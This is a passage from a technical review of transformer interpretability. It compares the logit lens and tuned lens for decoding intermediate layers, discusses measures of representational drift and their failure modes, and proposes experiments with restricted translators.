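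It recommends minimising the distance between the hidden states instead. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this can penalise too much, because it also counts differences in directions that the later layers do not use. When used to measure drift, a map trained on hidden states can therefore show a difference that has no effect on the output, whereas one trained on predictions can miss a difference in coordinates.

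### Where direct decoding fails

The early evidence against the logit lens came from GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged the logit lens's predictions over many tokens and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. The KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though they kept the last transformer layer in the lens. This means the logit lens gave words roughly 1/16 to 1/32 of the average probability that the final predictions gave them, weighted by how often the model predicts each word. By comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

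This bias also puts a lower limit on $K_I$. KL divergence is convex, so averaging both distributions over contexts can only reduce it:

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\,\|\,\mathbb{E}[q]\big)$$

The logit lens therefore missed the model's prediction by at least 4 to 5 bits per token at those layers. A constant offset between layers is enough to cause this kind of error, and a lens can remove it without using the hidden state, just by predicting common words more often. The error shows that direct decoding failed badly in GPT-Neo, but it is weak evidence of rotation.

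In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often the input token. This can happen without any drift, because both models use the same matrix to embed and unembed words, and the skip connection carries the token's embedding forward. The unembedding may therefore be reading that embedding at layers where the prediction is missing.

Belrose and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens for each, and the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout. Its perplexity also varied less between separately trained models. In BLOOM 560M it did better whether or not the lens kept the last transformer layer. An affine map can therefore repair much of the failure, but these experiments did not test how much a shift or a rotation alone could repair.

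The same pattern holds in newer models. In Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, Lombardo and colleagues measured how often each lens's top word matches the model's final top word. For the logit lens, they matched at about 1% of positions in the first range of layers, 3–10% in the long middle range and 30–50% in the last. For their trained translators, the rate was about 20% at layer 1 according to the abstract (a later passage gives 28–33%) and about 56% in the middle range. They conclude that the information is present from the earliest layers but misaligned with the unembedding.

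The 20% at layer 1 needs more careful interpretation. A hidden state there contains little besides the current token, but the next token can often be guessed from that alone, as "States" can from "United". A translator can learn such pairs directly, and the gap then measures computation done by the translator itself.

The training loss may also favour common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that frequent tokens tend to dominate KL divergence, so a tuned lens might learn good translations only for them. For the models it examines, "the" makes up 4–5% of the text. Always guessing "the" would fall well short of 20%, but a few common words and word pairs could account for much of that figure.

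*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a middle-layer decoding accuracy of about 0.05–0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30–0.36 with a learned linear lens. It attributes the difference to the hidden states being in a rotated frame. But the learned lens was not restricted to rotations, so the higher accuracy alone does not show that a rotation was needed.

In Oskin's 12-layer models, the final prediction became and remained the top decoded word at layer 9.2 on average. At 39% of positions, this happened only at the last layer. Oskin points out that no lens can show from a single hidden state whether the late layers added the answer or turned older content into it, because the state is the same either way.

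In a more direct experiment in *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin added vectors to the residual stream of one such model and measured how much of their direction remained at the output. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, and one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. He also reports that the stream carries an added vector in its original coordinates between the bottom two layers and the top one. If so, something other than a change of coordinates makes many middle layers hard to decode. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier finding that concept directions turn by 29° per layer, unless those directions turn mainly because layers add content to them.

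Some information never becomes readable. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studies a model that counts badly. Linear probes recovered the counts almost perfectly from hidden states averaged over the counted items ($R^2 = 0.997$), but the logit lens got at most 23.4% right from the same averages. At the last token, where the model answers, the logit lens peaked at 41.6%, and the final output was right only 38.6% of the time. The paper finds that the probe directions are orthogonal to the output directions. Training a translator to match the model's output doesn't push it to recover such counts, so the loss gap would miss them.

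The logit lens's failures can be useful when choosing a layer for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to look for the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which adding a vector changes the output most. The logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five groups of tasks, and the tuned lens for only one. On analogies, the logit lens pointed to layer 24, which was the best, while the tuned lens pointed to layer 21, where the vector had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. Yet the tuned lens read some middle layers much better, raising the score for geography at layer 22 from 0.260 to 0.698. The evidence covers one small model and five groups of tasks, but it suggests that a layer the tuned lens can read may still be too far from the output for an intervention that depends on the unembedding reading that layer directly.

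None of these studies correlates translator size, covariance similarity or cosine similarity with the logit lens's loss. The closest result links covariance similarity to transfer penalties, which are not measured by applying the unembedding directly.

### Causal checks of the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They define the influence of a unit vector $v$ on a function $f$, which can be the lens or the rest of the model, as

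$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)$$

where $r(h,v)$ replaces the component of $h$ along $v$ by its average over the data. They searched for the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's own hidden states and measured the effect on its final output.

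At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. It was less clear whether any direction had a small influence on the lens and a large one on the model, since even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

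A second check compared the kind of change as well as its size. For each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers took the ten most influential directions and replaced the part of one token's hidden state along them with the same part from another text. They compared the resulting change in the lens's prediction with the change in the model's output, using a cosine between changes in log-probability that gives less weight to rare words. The agreement rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Some rise is expected because fewer layers remain to alter the effect. Each lens was also tested on its own most influential directions, so the two were not compared on the same ones.

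These results support the tuned lens as a readout. If the lens relied mainly on correlations that the model does not use, removing the directions with the most influence on the lens would often leave the model's output unchanged. But part of the 0.89 correlation may come from variance. Replacing a component by its average changes the hidden state more when that component varies more, which tends to increase its influence on both the lens and the model. Comparing each influence with the variance along the same direction would show how much of the correlation remains after accounting for variance.

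The checks do not validate translator size. In the France example, removing the component along $u$ destroys the prediction "Paris" in both the lens and the model, whether the later layers move the feature or compute a new one from it. Doubling the translator changes its distance from the identity but none of the influences. A layer could reach a correlation of 0.89 with no drift or with a lot of it.

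### Translators in front of a sparse autoencoder

If the same features persist through the layers but their directions change, aligning the layers should reveal the persistence. Lawson and colleagues could test this because they had trained one sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of all layers. They expected a feature that became active at a token to stay active in later layers. Most features were active at several layers over many tokens, but for a single token a feature was usually active at only one layer.

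They expected features in three small Pythia models to persist across more layers after applying tuned-lens translators. The plots of activity by layer showed a modest increase, but the summary statistics gave conflicting results.

The first statistic divides the spread of a feature's activity over layers, pooled across all tokens, by the total spread over all features. It ranged from 54% to 88% across the standard autoencoders and fell to 37–41% with translators. The second divides a feature's spread over layers for a single token by its pooled spread. It was about 1–10% in the standard autoencoders and rose with translators. But the two ratios are linked, because the pooled spread is the numerator of the first and the denominator of the second. If the spread for a single token stays at 3% of the total while the first ratio falls from 60% to 40%, the second rises from 5% to 7.5% without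 any feature lasting across more layers.

Someone who thinks that drift is large can argue that the translators were the wrong tool, because their training aligns only what helps to predict the next token and leaves other directions nearly unchanged, while the autoencoder has to rebuild the whole hidden state. Translation did improve reconstruction in all three models. In Pythia-70m, unexplained variance fell from 0.097 to 0.030, though the first figure is for the original vectors and the second for the translated ones. With translation, replacing the real hidden states with the reconstructions harmed predictions less in two models but twice as much in Pythia-410m.

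Someone who thinks that drift is small can accept the result as evidence that layers replace features, but the autoencoder's design could also explain it. The autoencoder rescales the hidden states and keeps only the 32 strongest features at each layer and token. If a feature keeps the same direction and length while the residual stream around it grows, it becomes relatively weaker and can drop out of the top 32.

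A clear increase in persistence would also have been ambiguous. Translators move every layer towards the final prediction, so a feature for "Paris" could appear active at layers where the model has only represented "France".

### Where each measure goes wrong

The table lists the main failures of each measure. "False alarm" means the measure indicates drift where no existing information has moved or changed scale, and "miss" means it does not detect drift that is present.

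| Measure | Ignores | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator size, $\lVert A-I\rVert_F$ | The bias, and how much hidden states vary along each direction | The translator imitates later computation, or only rescales | The bias corrects a shift, one decisive direction moves, or training stops early |
| Covariance similarity | The mean, the sign, and which token has which state | A layer adds new information with a large variance | Hidden states reverse, equal-variance directions rotate, or a shared outlier dominates |
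| Raw cosine similarity | Overall length | A layer adds new information | A large shared mean hides the change, or a small feature moves |
| Centred cosine similarity | Overall length and the mean | A layer adds new information | The mean shifts, or a small feature moves |
| Loss gap, $G$ | Anything that does not affect the next-token prediction | The translator imitates later computation | Information moves that the model uses only for later tokens |

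Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three models that process images whether a certain object was in a picture, and trained probes to recover other details. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe on the best layer's hidden states identified the object's colour with 85% accuracy. A probe on the tuned lens's scores for the two main answer words, taken from every layer, reached 62%. The second probe had far fewer input values, so the comparison is uneven, but a lens clearly passes on only part of what a layer contains.

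### A test that holds depth fixed

A useful test of whether a measure predicts the logit lens's loss has to compare hidden states at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the network, across many models. Correlating the two across the layers of one model would show very little, because nearly everything changes with depth and even the layer number would predict the loss well.

For each model, one would train several restricted translators with the same loss and text, then measure their divergence on held-out text.

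| Translator | Form | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (logit lens) | $h$ | Nothing |
| Shift | $h+b$ | A change of mean |
| Scale | $Dh+b$, with $D$ diagonal and positive | Also uneven stretching along the stored coordinates |
| Rotation | $Qh+b$, with $Q$ orthogonal | Also a change of directions |
| Full | $Ah+b$ | All of these, and linear computation |

Suppose the divergences are 6.0 bits for the logit lens, 3.5 for the shift, 3.3 for the scale, 3.2 for the rotation and 1.4 for the full translator. The loss gap is then 4.6 bits, of which the shift accounts for 2.5 and the rotation adds only 0.3. A large translator at this layer would mostly reflect something other than rotated coordinates.

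The next step is to correlate each measure, across models, with the logit lens's divergence $K_I$ and with the reductions in divergence $K_I-K_b$, $K_b-K_D$ and $K_b-K_Q$, where $K_D$ is the divergence of the scale translator. A good measure of distance from the unembedding's coordinates would predict both $K_I$ and the reductions. A measure that predicts $K_I$ but none of the reductions probably reflects that the model has not yet computed the answer at that layer. Translator size should be measured in a way that ignores scale, such as the angle between $A$ and the identity, and covariance and cosine similarity should compare the chosen layer with the last.

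Models that differ only in their training seed share an architecture and data, but they may be too similar to test whether the measures predict readability. The five converged seeds in *Through the Looking Glass* have perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7. With only five models, a correlation also has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.44 for twenty models. Oskin's training method could widen the range of readability. He trained some models with pressure on every layer to be readable by the unembedding, and they matched ordinary models on perplexity and two language benchmarks. They also used fewer dimensions in the early phase, about 14 instead of 25, so readability was not the only difference.

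Inserting a rotation $Q$ after some layer of a trained model, and rotating all later weights to match, including the unembedding, also gives a control with a known answer. With the normalisation adjustments described by Ashkboos and colleagues, this leaves the model's predictions and the hidden states before $Q$ unchanged. Only the relation between those hidden states and the unembedding changes. Increasing the angle of $Q$ from zero gives a series of models with known amounts of added drift at the same depth. The rotation translator should reach the same divergence in all of them, since it can include $Q$. A measure that does not change along this series cannot be measuring distance from the unembedding's coordinates.

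One weakness of the rotation translator is that it can imitate some computation, as in the France example. One can limit this by fitting a second rotation to the final hidden states, as *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* does with a target layer, and then measuring the divergence of its predictions on new text. The second rotation isn't fitted to the model's predictions, so it has less opportunity to learn to predict the answer. If both rotations repair the logit lens about equally well, a change of coordinates is the more likely explanation. If only the rotation trained on predictions repairs it, the improvement probably comes from anticipating the output.
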